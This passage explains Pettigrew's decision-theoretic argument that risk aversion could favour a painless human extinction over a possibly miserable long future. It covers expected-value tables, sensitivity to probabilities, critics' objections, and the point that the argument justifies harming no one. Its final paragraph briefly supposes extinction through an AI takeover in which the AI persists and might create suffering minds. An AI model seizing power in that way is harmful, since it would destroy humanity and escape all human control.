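| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10 | 40% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 0 | 50% | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −100 | 5% | +1 | −2 |

The Happy Future Fund adds 220 to expected value, and the Quiet End Foundation subtracts 20. If the donor squares the chances, the fund subtracts about 118 and the foundation adds about 326. The ranking reverses because the donor now gives much more weight to avoiding the miserable future than to reaching the happy one.

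A high severity ratio can have the same effect without any risk aversion. In this example, the foundation has the highest expected value of the three options once the miserable future is more than 1.8 times as bad as the happy one is good.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If the happy future already had a 50% chance and extinction only 5%, the fund would be the best option even for the risk-averse donor. With Pettigrew's original probabilities, the fund would be better than doing nothing if it added less than about an eighth as much to the chance of the miserable future as to the chance of the happy one. He assumes that it adds a third as much, and he calls the reasons for his figures speculative.

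Critics also question why donors should be risk-averse on behalf of others. Pettigrew thinks that moral decisions should reflect the risk attitudes of everyone they affect, with extra weight for the most cautious. One objection is that he gives too little reason for combining people's attitudes this way, especially when most of them do not exist yet.

The argument would not justify harming anyone. The Quiet End Foundation is painless by definition, but any real attempt to end humanity would kill people who want to live, and it could fail and leave the survivors in a more violent world. Even critics who expect the future to be bad reject such attempts, partly because they think people with different values should cooperate.

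Extinction through AI takeover would differ from the quiet end in Pettigrew's example because the AI would remain and might create minds that suffered. There would still be a risk of a long and miserable future, so a risk-averse person has no reason to welcome such an extinction. They have a stronger reason to work on making miserable futures less likely, because moving probability from the worst outcome to any other is an improvement whatever their attitude to risk.
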